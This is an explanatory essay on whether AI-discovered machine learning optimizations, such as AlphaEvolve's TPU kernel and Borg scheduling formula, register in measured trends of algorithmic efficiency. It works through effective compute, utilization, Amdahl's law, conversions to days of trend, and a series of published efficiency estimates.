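# Whether AI-discovered machine learning optimizations register in aggregate efficiency trends

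## The question, the terms and the units of comparison

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling for more than a decade. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Human researchers found nearly all of the improvements behind this decline, which included better model designs, training methods and data. Since 2025, AI companies have reported that AI systems are finding some of them too.

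It is hard to tell from such reports how much of the overall decline comes from AI, because the figures are in different units. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced a coding agent of that name, reported that the agent had made one operation in the training of Gemini models 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1%. Both figures describe a one-time saving of time on chips, whereas the long decline is a yearly rate that researchers usually measure in arithmetic operations. Comparing the two takes a few definitions and some arithmetic with logarithms.

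### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For the usual language model design, training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, as defined in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If a new method reaches the same benchmark score with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since better training data counts too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, suspects that data accounts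 for most of the progress. The efficiency trend is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year, for example 3x.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer has three times as much physical compute as last year and methods that are twice as efficient, its effective compute has grown sixfold. It can train a model that would have required six times last year's compute with last year's methods. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses the term in the same way: if the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every year, effective compute doubles every year even if physical compute stays constant.

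This accounting assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some of the most important innovations save a greater proportion of compute in larger runs. A figure such as "3x a year" therefore applies to a particular scale of training.

### Kernels and utilization

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) or another accelerator. A better kernel typically does the same arithmetic in less time, for example by fetching data from memory less often so that the chip's arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data.

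Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines it in this way, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the formula for one chip:

utilization = tokens per second × operations per token / peak operations per second

For example, according to the forum post *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100 chips for 14.8 days, using 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A V100 has a peak rate of 125 trillion operations a second, so the cluster could in theory have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. Utilization was therefore about 20%.

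Utilization in later runs varies a good deal. The training runs behind *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, averaged 558 trillion operations a second, 56% of the chips' nominal peak of 989 trillion. That peak may be unreachable. One engineering handbook gives 794.5 trillion as the achievable maximum for matrix multiplication, and the same runs reached 70% of that figure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on newer chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian-first language models, reports utilization of about 50% for the intermediate sizes and only about one eighth for the smallest model. Utilization falls when data movement rather than arithmetic limits speed, although the chip can still appear busy.

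Written out in full, then, effective compute has five factors:

effective compute = chips × time × peak rate × utilization × algorithmic efficiency

The first four make up physical training compute. A faster kernel raises utilization but does not change algorithmic efficiency. On a strict reading, then, an AI-written kernel adds nothing to an efficiency trend measured in operations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early attempt to measure such a trend, explicitly excludes gains from higher GPU utilization or improved kernels.

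Efficiency can be measured in chip-hours as well as operations, and *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* does both. Its central estimate, with wide error bars, is that about four years after GPT-3, OpenAI could have trained a comparable model with 170 times fewer operations and, after adjusting for the higher peak rate of newer chips, about 413 times less hardware time. The difference, a factor of roughly 2.5, comes from hardware efficiency, which includes higher utilization and number formats that take less work per operation. The gap can be wider still in dollars. Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold fall in the operations needed to reach a certain accuracy in image classification. For the same accuracy, entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60, but that figure also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and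 higher utilization.

Comparing the size of a kernel's saving with the efficiency trend is still reasonable. A developer who saves 1% of chip time and one who saves 1% of operations can both train the same model with 1% less hardware. However, the saving may not appear in the published trend.

### Days of trend

Efficiency gains multiply because each one reduces the compute that remains after the others. Two methods that each halve the compute together reduce it to a quarter. Efficiency gains also multiply with growth in hardware. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency to get 7.5 million times the effective compute.

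Logarithms turn such products into sums, so growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Cunningham and colleagues model a yearly tripling as a growth rate of ln(3), about 1.10 a year, where ln is the natural logarithm. Some researchers report a halving time instead of a yearly factor. Halving every H months equals a factor of 2^(12/H) a year, so a halving time of eight months is about 2.8x a year.

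The size of a single optimization can then be put as a length of time. Its days of trend are the time the overall efficiency trend takes to deliver the same gain:

days of trend = 365 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly factor)

The gain is the old cost divided by the new one. A hypothetical optimization that shortens a training run by 1% has a gain of 1/0.99, or 1.0101, and the logarithm of that is 0.01005. Dividing this by the logarithm of the annual efficiency trend gives the time the trend takes to produce the same gain. At 3x a year the divisor is 1.0986, so the optimization is worth about 3.3 days. At 10x a year it is worth 1.6 days, and at 1.5x a year 9 days. Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates of the trend that range from 1.5x to 10x a year, so any estimate of a contribution's size in days is uncertain too.

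| Cut in training time | At 1.5x a year | At 3x a year | At 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 days | 3.3 days | 1.6 days |
| 3% | 27 days | 10 days | 4.8 days |
| 10% | 95 days | 35 days | 17 days |
| 50% | 624 days | 230 days | 110 days |

Converting percentage gains to days of trend allows them to be added. Ten successive cuts of 1% shorten a run by 9.6%, rather than 10%, which equals 33 days of trend at 3x a year. The sum holds only if the optimizations are independent, which is often doubtful. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives the example of a change to a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to the others), which may yield less once engineers have also altered the neighboring layers. Hernandez and Brown also warn that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. Adding up separately published gains will overstate the total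 wherever they overlap.

### From one operation to a whole training run

Most reports of AI-written code concern one kernel, and a kernel occupies only part of a training run. Amdahl's law gives the conversion:

saving on the whole = the part's share of the time × saving on the part

Amdahl's law goes back to a 1967 paper by the computer architect Gene Amdahl, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. He argued that the "housekeeping" a program must do in sequence would alone limit a machine with many processors to five to seven times the sequential rate. He made the argument in words, and later authors supplied the formula.

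Suppose one operation takes up 10% of a training run, and an AI system writes a kernel that cuts the operation's time by 30%. The run gets 3% shorter, which is equal to about 10 days of progress if efficiency triples each year. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the run would be only 10% shorter, equal to about 35 days. A second 30% cut would shorten the run by just 2.2%, because the operation takes up only 7.2% of the run after the first cut.

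A report that an operation is "30% faster" can mean that it takes 30% less time, or that it runs at 1.3 times the old rate and so takes 23% less time. In the example, the first would save 3% of the run and the second 2.3%.

### Lasting and one-off gains, direct and indirect contributions

A level gain raises efficiency once and leaves the later rate of growth unchanged. On a logarithmic graph, the line steps up and then runs parallel to its old course. A growth gain makes the line steeper. The two can look alike at first. If efficiency grows 3x a year, a one-off improvement of 10% puts it 32 days ahead of the old trend, and the lead is still 32 days a decade later. A rise in the growth rate from 3x to 3.3x a year puts efficiency 32 days ahead after one year, 63 after two and 317 after ten.

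Kernel improvements are almost inevitably level gains, because utilization has a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed, and doubling the speed of a whole training run equals 230 days of progress at 3x a year. Even a run at the 21% utilization reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* could speed up by at most a factor of 4.8, or about 17 months of progress at that rate, and no real run comes close to 100% utilization.

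A steady supply of level gains can still look like a growth gain while it lasts. If an AI system found a new 1% cut every month, it would add about 40 days of progress each year at a rate of 3x a year, until the easy savings ran out. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They say it is temporary because gains reach ceilings and because AI does not improve every part of the work. If the cost of training is the sum of the costs of two processes, reducing one cannot bring the total below the cost of the other, which is Amdahl's law in a different setting. They distinguish growth spurts from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each advance raises the rate of further advance even with human labor and compute fixed.

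AI can also contribute directly or indirectly, and the *AlphaEvolve* announcement illustrates both. The kernel that the agent produced is a direct contribution because the AI system supplied the improvement itself. Google DeepMind also reported that kernel optimization now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Any improvements the experts find in the time they save are an indirect contribution.

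The days-of-trend formula works for the direct kind but not the indirect kind, because a researcher who works faster has not yet made anything more efficient. Converting a productivity figure requires knowing how much additional efficiency researchers find when they get more done. The increase is probably less than proportional. As Cunningham and colleagues note, labor is only a fraction of what research requires, and researchers whose code is ready sooner may still have to wait for chips to test it on. However, help that reaches every later project is more likely to produce a growth gain than any single kernel.

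### Real, large, detectable

Three questions about any reported contribution need separate answers. Is it real, meaning that an AI system supplied the key idea or code and the gain holds up outside the test that first showed it? Is it large, measured in days of trend? Could the available measures detect it?

Answering yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. Engineers can confirm that a new kernel cuts training time by 1% by timing runs with and without it. But if efficiency improves 3x a year, that cut equals only 3.3 days of progress, too little to detect when Ho of Epoch AI puts his own 80% interval for the yearly factor at 2x to 50x. A much larger contribution could also go unseen if it improved hardware utilization while researchers were counting operations, or if AI systems took over work that people would otherwise have done at the same pace. A visible acceleration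 wouldn't identify AI as the cause either, because the companies have been adding staff and chips over the same years.

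## Statistical estimates of the efficiency trend and what they leave out

Developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods to see how much compute the methods save. Researchers instead estimate the efficiency trend by collecting published models of different ages and sizes and calculating how much of the improvement over time the growth in size cannot explain. Their central estimates range from about 1.6x to 20x a year, partly because the data are noisy and partly because the studies hold different things fixed.

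### An eight-month halving time

Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by perplexity on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of a text, and its logarithm is the model's loss. Lower is better for both.

They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

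L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Under this formula, a model from 2013 and a model from 2023 with the same N and D have the same loss. To account for better methods, Ho's team made each parameter and token count for more over time by replacing N with N × e^(at) and D with D × e^(bt), where t is the time in years. They then fitted a, b and the other constants to the 231 models.

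Training compute is proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If each doubled every 16 months, for example, effective compute would double every eight months. The fit gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year. The headline figure of eight months equals 2.8x a year.

The uncertainty is large, and it grew between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. In the published version, they gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5x to 64x a year. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one from the same data, but Epoch AI attributes the wider range to updated data.

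The main difficulty is separating the effects of compute and methods, because newer models tend to be both larger and better designed. Epoch AI acknowledges this in its summary of the paper and warns that the method cannot reliably estimate the effect of any single innovation. In the same summary, it attributes 60–95% of the performance gains to more compute and data, and 5–40% to better algorithms.

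The estimate also implicitly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has worked on the same question, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. Ho himself calls the objection potentially devastating on Epoch AI, which says the true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of the estimate.

### Gains that depend on scale

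At 2.8x a year, the improvement between 2012 and 2023 comes to about 22,000x. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (first released in November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations behind that improvement. They took a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its components with older versions one at a time, including the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training), the position encodings and the normalization layers. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

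Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two individually. Multiplying the separate factors, including the one for replacing LSTMs (an older design) with transformers, gives a predicted total saving of 21.7x, but the measured saving with all the changes together was only 7.9x.

That left most of the 22,000x unexplained, so the team trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, the team estimated that switching to early transformers cuts compute by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better division of compute between parameters and data, also matters more at larger scale and contributes a factor of 3.7. The remaining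 innovations contribute 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation is the weak point because, as Epoch AI notes, the paper applies its results to training runs about five orders of magnitude larger than any it tested. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The estimate has also changed slightly, since the version Epoch quotes gave 2.23x a year. A 6.5x gap to the 22,000x figure remains, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest could come from data selection, better tokenizers, many smaller innovations or an error in the extrapolation.

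If the finding is roughly right, though, part of the measured trend does not come from new discoveries. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage were ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, an analyst could record a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, about 1.4x a year, over seven years in which no algorithm improved.

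One commenter on the post doubted that the 2024 estimate makes this mistake, because its dataset includes small models from later years. If those were no better than small models from earlier years, the fit should find no progress. That is correct in principle, but Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time. These predicted unseen models almost as well as the formula they chose, so the data do not clearly separate the two explanations.

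The measured rate also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at 2x relative to ordinary transformers.

This affects how large AI contributions look. The paper attributes a 2.6x gain to innovations that don't depend on scale, which is only about 9% a year over eleven years. At that rate, a 1% cut in training cost equals about six weeks of progress, instead of three days under the overall trend. The six-week figure makes the cut look too important, because the 2.6x leaves out better data and better tokenizers. But many AI-discovered optimizations are small, local improvements like those the 2.6x does include, so it seems a bit unfair to compare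 them only with a trend that owes most of its growth to the transformer and to bigger budgets.

Gundlach has also measured progress at a fixed model size, using records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible. The number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. The contest keeps the dataset and approximate model size constant, so this figure excludes gains from better data or larger scale.

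### Estimates from benchmark scores

Later studies mostly replaced perplexity with benchmark scores, and they found faster progress. Some use what Epoch AI calls the "lines on a graph" approach. The analyst picks a narrow band of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measures the slope of the line through them.

A trend line fitted to only a few models can give an absurd estimate of yearly efficiency gains. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. Analysts deal with this by taking the median of many lines. In 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, used this method and got a median of 16x a year. His overall guess was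 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Scher's figure is a catch-up rate, which measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls. A developer that is catching up can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, but the developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI explains that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level with less compute without raising the highest level that a given amount of compute can reach. Catch-up rates may therefore exceed the rate of efficiency improvement at the frontier.

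In December 2025, Ho and new co-authors published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places models that took different benchmarks on one capability scale. Their main statistical model estimated that efficiency grew 6x a year, with 95% intervals from 2x to 50x across model families. An ordinary regression gave 20x (7x to 40x), and direct comparison of models gave about 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x. The choice of method alone changed the central estimate more than threefold. Another statistical model, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, gave 3x (2x to 40x).

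Epoch AI lists all of these results along with Ho's own best guess of 10x a year, which also covers post-training, the stage after the main training run that teaches a model to follow instructions and to reason. Ho's sanity check gives a lower figure of 2x to 5x a year, based on comparisons between models trained with similar amounts of compute. For example, the open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

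A rate of 10x a year is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. This is one reason Ho credits better training data with most of the progress, an argument he takes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Companies now filter web text heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate much of their data with other models. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the capability of the original BERT and used 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and training compute is usually counted this way.

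This could help explain why benchmark studies find faster progress than the 2024 estimate. Better training data improves benchmark scores a lot, but as Byrnes points out, it does little for perplexity on a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because some of the studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress. Ho is also not convinced that the explanation fits the numbers.

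Data also makes it harder to determine AI's share of efficiency gains. A model that writes training text using a procedure people devised has not discovered an optimization, even if its text makes up most of the new data behind a large gain.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Central yearly factor | Interval | Value of a 1% cut in days of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's speedrun measurement | Loss, dataset and approximate model size | 1.6x | – | 7.8 |
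| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss and dataset, with LSTMs as the reference | 2.1x | – | 4.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Perplexity on three text collections | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x (90%) | 3.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main model, via Epoch AI | Score on a scale that combines many benchmarks | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%, across model families) | 2.0 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Capability, with post-training compute included | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | 1.6 |
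| Scher's catch-up median, via Epoch AI | A narrow band of capability | 16x | 2x to 200x (80%, around his guess of 20x) | 1.3 |

A 1% cut corresponds to six times as many days in the top row as in the bottom row. For pre-training, 3x a year remains a reasonable round estimate, but even the first digit is uncertain.

### What a count of operations cannot register

Every estimate in the table counts operations, so a faster kernel doesn't change it. The formula behind the 2024 estimate, for example, uses only a model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and number of training tokens, none of which depends on how long the training run takes.

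Gundlach and colleagues give FlashAttention as an example from before the era of AI-written kernels. They say this method of computing attention saves time and energy "without changing FLOP counts". Their reconstruction of the trend does not include it, although researchers and companies adopted it widely.

The developer will probably use the saved time. If it trains the model on more tokens, D rises and the model improves, but the formula attributes the improvement to greater compute.

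A better kernel can be counted in the efficiency trend by mistake when a company does not disclose a model's parameter and token counts. An analyst may then estimate training compute from the number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilization. If the kernel has raised the real utilization above the assumed figure, the analyst will underestimate the compute, and the model will look more algorithmically efficient than it is.

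Other measures register other things:

| Improvement | Operations needed for a given performance | Wall-clock time on fixed hardware | Price per token | Capability indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel | No | Yes | If the deployed model uses it and the seller passes on the saving | Only if the developer uses the saved time for more training |
| Better cluster scheduler | No | Not for a single run on reserved chips, but yes for a data center's whole workload | If the seller passes on the saving | Only if the freed chips do more training |
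| Better optimizer or architecture | Yes, though the amount may depend on scale | Yes, unless each training step becomes slower | If the model needs less work per token | Yes |
| Better chip circuit | No | No, because the hardware itself changes | If the new chips lower costs and the seller passes on the saving | Only if the new chips allow more training |
| Better training data | Yes for benchmark scores, but little for perplexity on a fixed text | Yes, unless the test prescribes the data | If a smaller model becomes good enough | Yes |

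The improvements that Google DeepMind has reported from AlphaEvolve include changes to kernels, chip circuits and the cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines in a data center. The first column has a "No" for each of these. The best-known examples of AI-discovered optimization therefore barely register in the best-known measure of progress, whatever their size.

Prices reflect more kinds of improvement, but they also reflect commercial decisions. Byrnes cites an estimate by Gundlach and others that the price of running a model of constant quality falls about 3x a year for algorithmic reasons. They used only open models, which many companies can host, to reduce the effect of profit margins. They also divided out the falling price of hardware, which would remove the benefit of a better chip circuit as well. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the decline, since each new generation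 of large models is used to produce better small ones.

Capability indices such as the ECI have the opposite problem to operation counts. Every optimization in the table can raise them once the developer uses the savings to build a better model, but buying more chips can also raise them.

### Systems work and constant utilization

Byrnes argues that measuring utilization and adding its growth to the trend would make little difference, because utilization barely grows. As chips get faster and clusters get larger, the chips spend more of their time waiting for one another, so engineers have to keep improving the software just to prevent utilization from falling. If a company achieves the same utilization as last year on a much bigger cluster, an outsider will see growth in compute but no progress in software, even if it took hundreds of improvements to keep utilization constant.

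Like Cunningham and colleagues, Byrnes stresses that the gains from such work are limited. For a fixed combination of model and hardware, he guesses that optimization might yield a 20-fold gain over a careless first version and perhaps a 3-fold gain over one that engineers have already tuned for some months. Both numbers are rough, since he says he has no experience training language models.

The 20 was in fact the subject of a dispute. An earlier version of the post credited systems work with up to 20x, and a commenter replied that published utilization figures leave room for no more than about 2x:

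| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | About 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | About 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | About 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | About 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The highest figure is 1.8 times the lowest, and there is no steady rise. Byrnes accepted the data and rewrote the passage, so Byrnes and the commenter now largely agree. The individual figures deserve some caution because the list is a small selection and the commenter disclosed that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the reply.

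Engineering work can be valuable even if it only keeps utilization flat. Byrnes gives the example of a company whose utilization drops from 60% to 40% when it expands its cluster, and whose engineers then bring it back to 60%. Their work makes the expanded cluster 1.5 times as productive, which equals 135 days of progress at the trend rate of 3x a year, but utilization is only back where it started. If an AI system had written all of the code for the repair, nobody could find its large contribution in the data.

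Counting that repair as algorithmic progress can count the same gain twice. The company has also bought more chips, and its growth in compute is already calculated with them running at 60%, so multiplying that growth by the algorithmic gain would include the repair in both. Byrnes suspects that this inflates a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the gain from new ideas at about 4x a year and included better use of hardware among them. The same can happen when a new chip supports arithmetic with fewer bits per number and engineers find a way to train with it, because the gain could count as either hardware or software.

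Byrnes breaks down the falling cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on that model in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project reaches the same performance for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes tentatively attributes 6x of the reduction to cheaper hardware, 5x to better learning algorithms, 8x to better data and 2.5x to systems work, though he did not check this split in detail. On a logarithmic scale, systems work would account for about 14% of the total.

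### Software gains between MLPerf rounds

MLPerf Training, a public benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures much of what operation counts miss. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that it measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. All entrants in the main division train the same model on the same data, so when the time falls from one round to the next on the same chips, better software is the likely cause.

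In the latest round, v6.1 of November 2026, AMD raised performance on unchanged hardware by about 20%, and NVIDIA by 20–85% depending on the model, according to *MLPerf Training v6.1* by the German hardware magazine Hardwareluxx. At the trend rate of 3x a year, a 20% gain takes 61 days and an 85% gain takes 204 days. About 150 days had passed since the previous round.

Published times allow a rough check on one of these gains. NVIDIA reported that 8,192 of its GB300 chips completed the test based on the DeepSeek-V3 model in 2.02 minutes in round v6.0, in June 2026. Hardwareluxx reported that the same number of GB300s took 1.53 minutes in November. The November run was 1.32 times as fast, which equals 92 days of improvement at the trend rate. The two entries may come from different clusters, but the result fits the reported range.

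Extending these rates over several years would be a mistake. DeepSeek-V3 was new to the suite in June, so engineers had little time to tune for it. On an older test, fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, 512 chips of the same generation took 0.40 minutes in NVIDIA's November 2025 results and 0.4 minutes in its June 2026 results. Rounding could conceal a small improvement, but the contrast with DeepSeek-V3 is what one would expect if easy savings run out.

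MLPerf times also illustrate why utilization is hard to maintain. According to the times in Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, a cluster of 8,192 GB300s was only 2.7 times as fast as one of 2,048, so each chip in the larger cluster contributed about a third less. This is a harsher test than real training, where the model and data usually grow with the cluster. The losses can be slight at smaller sizes. NVIDIA (2026) reports more than 97% scaling efficiency for its new Vera Rubin chips between 256 and 1,024 GPUs, and Google reports 96% for its own chips in clusters of up to 4,096.

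For v6.0, NVIDIA described each software change separately. The kernel for the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that decides which parameters each token uses, became five times as fast. Together with several related changes, this improved the whole run by 5%. By Amdahl's law, the router kernel took up at most about 6% of the original time. Overlapping communication between chips with computation gave another 8%, and dividing work more evenly between groups of chips gave 4%. Merging kernels and removing delays caused by the central processor gave more than 8% on DeepSeek-V3 but 93% on gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model. If the four gains on DeepSeek-V3 are independent, they multiply to about 1.27x, equivalent to about 80 days of progress at the trend rate.

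None of this can be credited to AI. Just before reporting the same-hardware gains, Hardwareluxx remarks that coding agents are now good enough to monitor training and adapt kernels, but it does not name any kernel that an agent wrote or say how much of the gain came from agents. NVIDIA credits close collaboration between its hardware and software teams. Those engineers may well have used AI tools, but there is no record of what they would have achieved without them. The explanations also come from the vendors, and MLCommons attaches a disclaimer to the ones it publishes in its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026).

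Some of the gain may come from shorter number formats rather than from better code in the ordinary sense. In v6.0, AMD (2026) introduced a method of training with four-bit numbers. Chips that support the format can process these numbers faster than longer ones. Hardwareluxx describes a wider move toward such formats and says that future rounds will require entrants to state which one they used. Analysts could then separate the effect of number formats from that of other software changes. To isolate AI's contribution as well, they would need entrants to state who or what wrote the code.

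## Optimizations reported from company production systems

Since 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all described specific improvements to their own software or chips that they credit to AI. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts can establish that a result is possible, but they have no control group and do not show how common the result is. The companies also chose which cases to publish, and almost all of the figures come from their own measurements.

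Some of the reported improvements save computing time, while others save engineers' time or space on a chip. The formula for days of trend applies only to savings of computing time that the company reports for a whole system rather than for one kernel or circuit.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, improves a program by trial and error. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the agent may change and writes an evaluation function, which gives any version of the program a score (its speed, for example). The agent then repeats four steps:

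1. It takes some of the better programs from a database of earlier attempts and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to one of these programs.
3. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The program and its score go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The 2025 version used a fast model for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. The database keeps a varied population of programs so that the search does not refine only one idea.

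An earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, worked in a similar way but needed millions of proposals to improve a function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can change hundreds of lines. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) is otherwise fairly skeptical, calls the drop in proposals remarkable. With fewer proposals to test, AlphaEvolve can test each one more thoroughly, for up to about 100 compute-hours according to Google DeepMind.

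The evaluation function makes the language model's mistakes fairly harmless, since slow or wrong programs get low scores and the search moves on. It also limits what the agent can work on. Kernels suit the method very well because a computer can check their output and measure their running time within seconds, whereas a fair test of a new frontier language model design might require a large training run. The method therefore favors improvements in utilization, which operation counts don't measure.

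### Google's results from 2025

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The matrices in a large model do not fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles. If the tiles are the wrong size, the arithmetic units spend more time waiting for data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

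Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find a new rule for dividing up the work of a kernel used to train Gemini. DeepMind collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave the agent half of them to work on, and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It could not introduce errors into the results, because it changes only how the kernel divides the work.

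By Amdahl's law, these two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the old rate, the kernel takes 18.7% less time, and its share was 1% divided by 18.7%, or about 5.3%. If it means 23% less time, the share was about 4.3%. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the kernel's time to zero, Gemini's training would have become only about 5% shorter, which equals 17 days of progress at 3x a year.

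The 5% is rough because the reported 1% may have been rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between about 3% and 8%. The 23% is also an average, and Google DeepMind does not say whether it weighted that average toward the shapes that take the most training time. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model, so a share of only 5% suggests that the rule applies to a small part of that arithmetic or helps least with the most common shapes.

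The scheduling rule affects Google's data centers as a whole. Borg, the scheduler there, can leave resources stranded. For example, a machine with no free memory cannot accept another job even if half of its processor capacity is idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the same fraction for memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favors machines on which the job would use the same fraction of both free resources. A machine where the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4, and one where it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, so Borg would choose the first.

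Google DeepMind has better evidence for this result than for the others. It tested the formula on recent workloads that the agent had not seen, then deployed it everywhere, and measurements after deployment matched the simulations. On average, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. At a rate of 3x a year, that equals 2.3 days of progress, but only if one treats all of Google's computing as a single training run. Much of that computing serves other purposes, and a shortage of ordinary processors or memory is not usually what limits training on TPUs.

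The 0.7% may also overstate what AlphaEvolve added, because another method might have achieved some of the gain. Google DeepMind considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, but chose AlphaEvolve's formula because it performed better and was easier to understand. The formula had already been in use for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's announcement that month.

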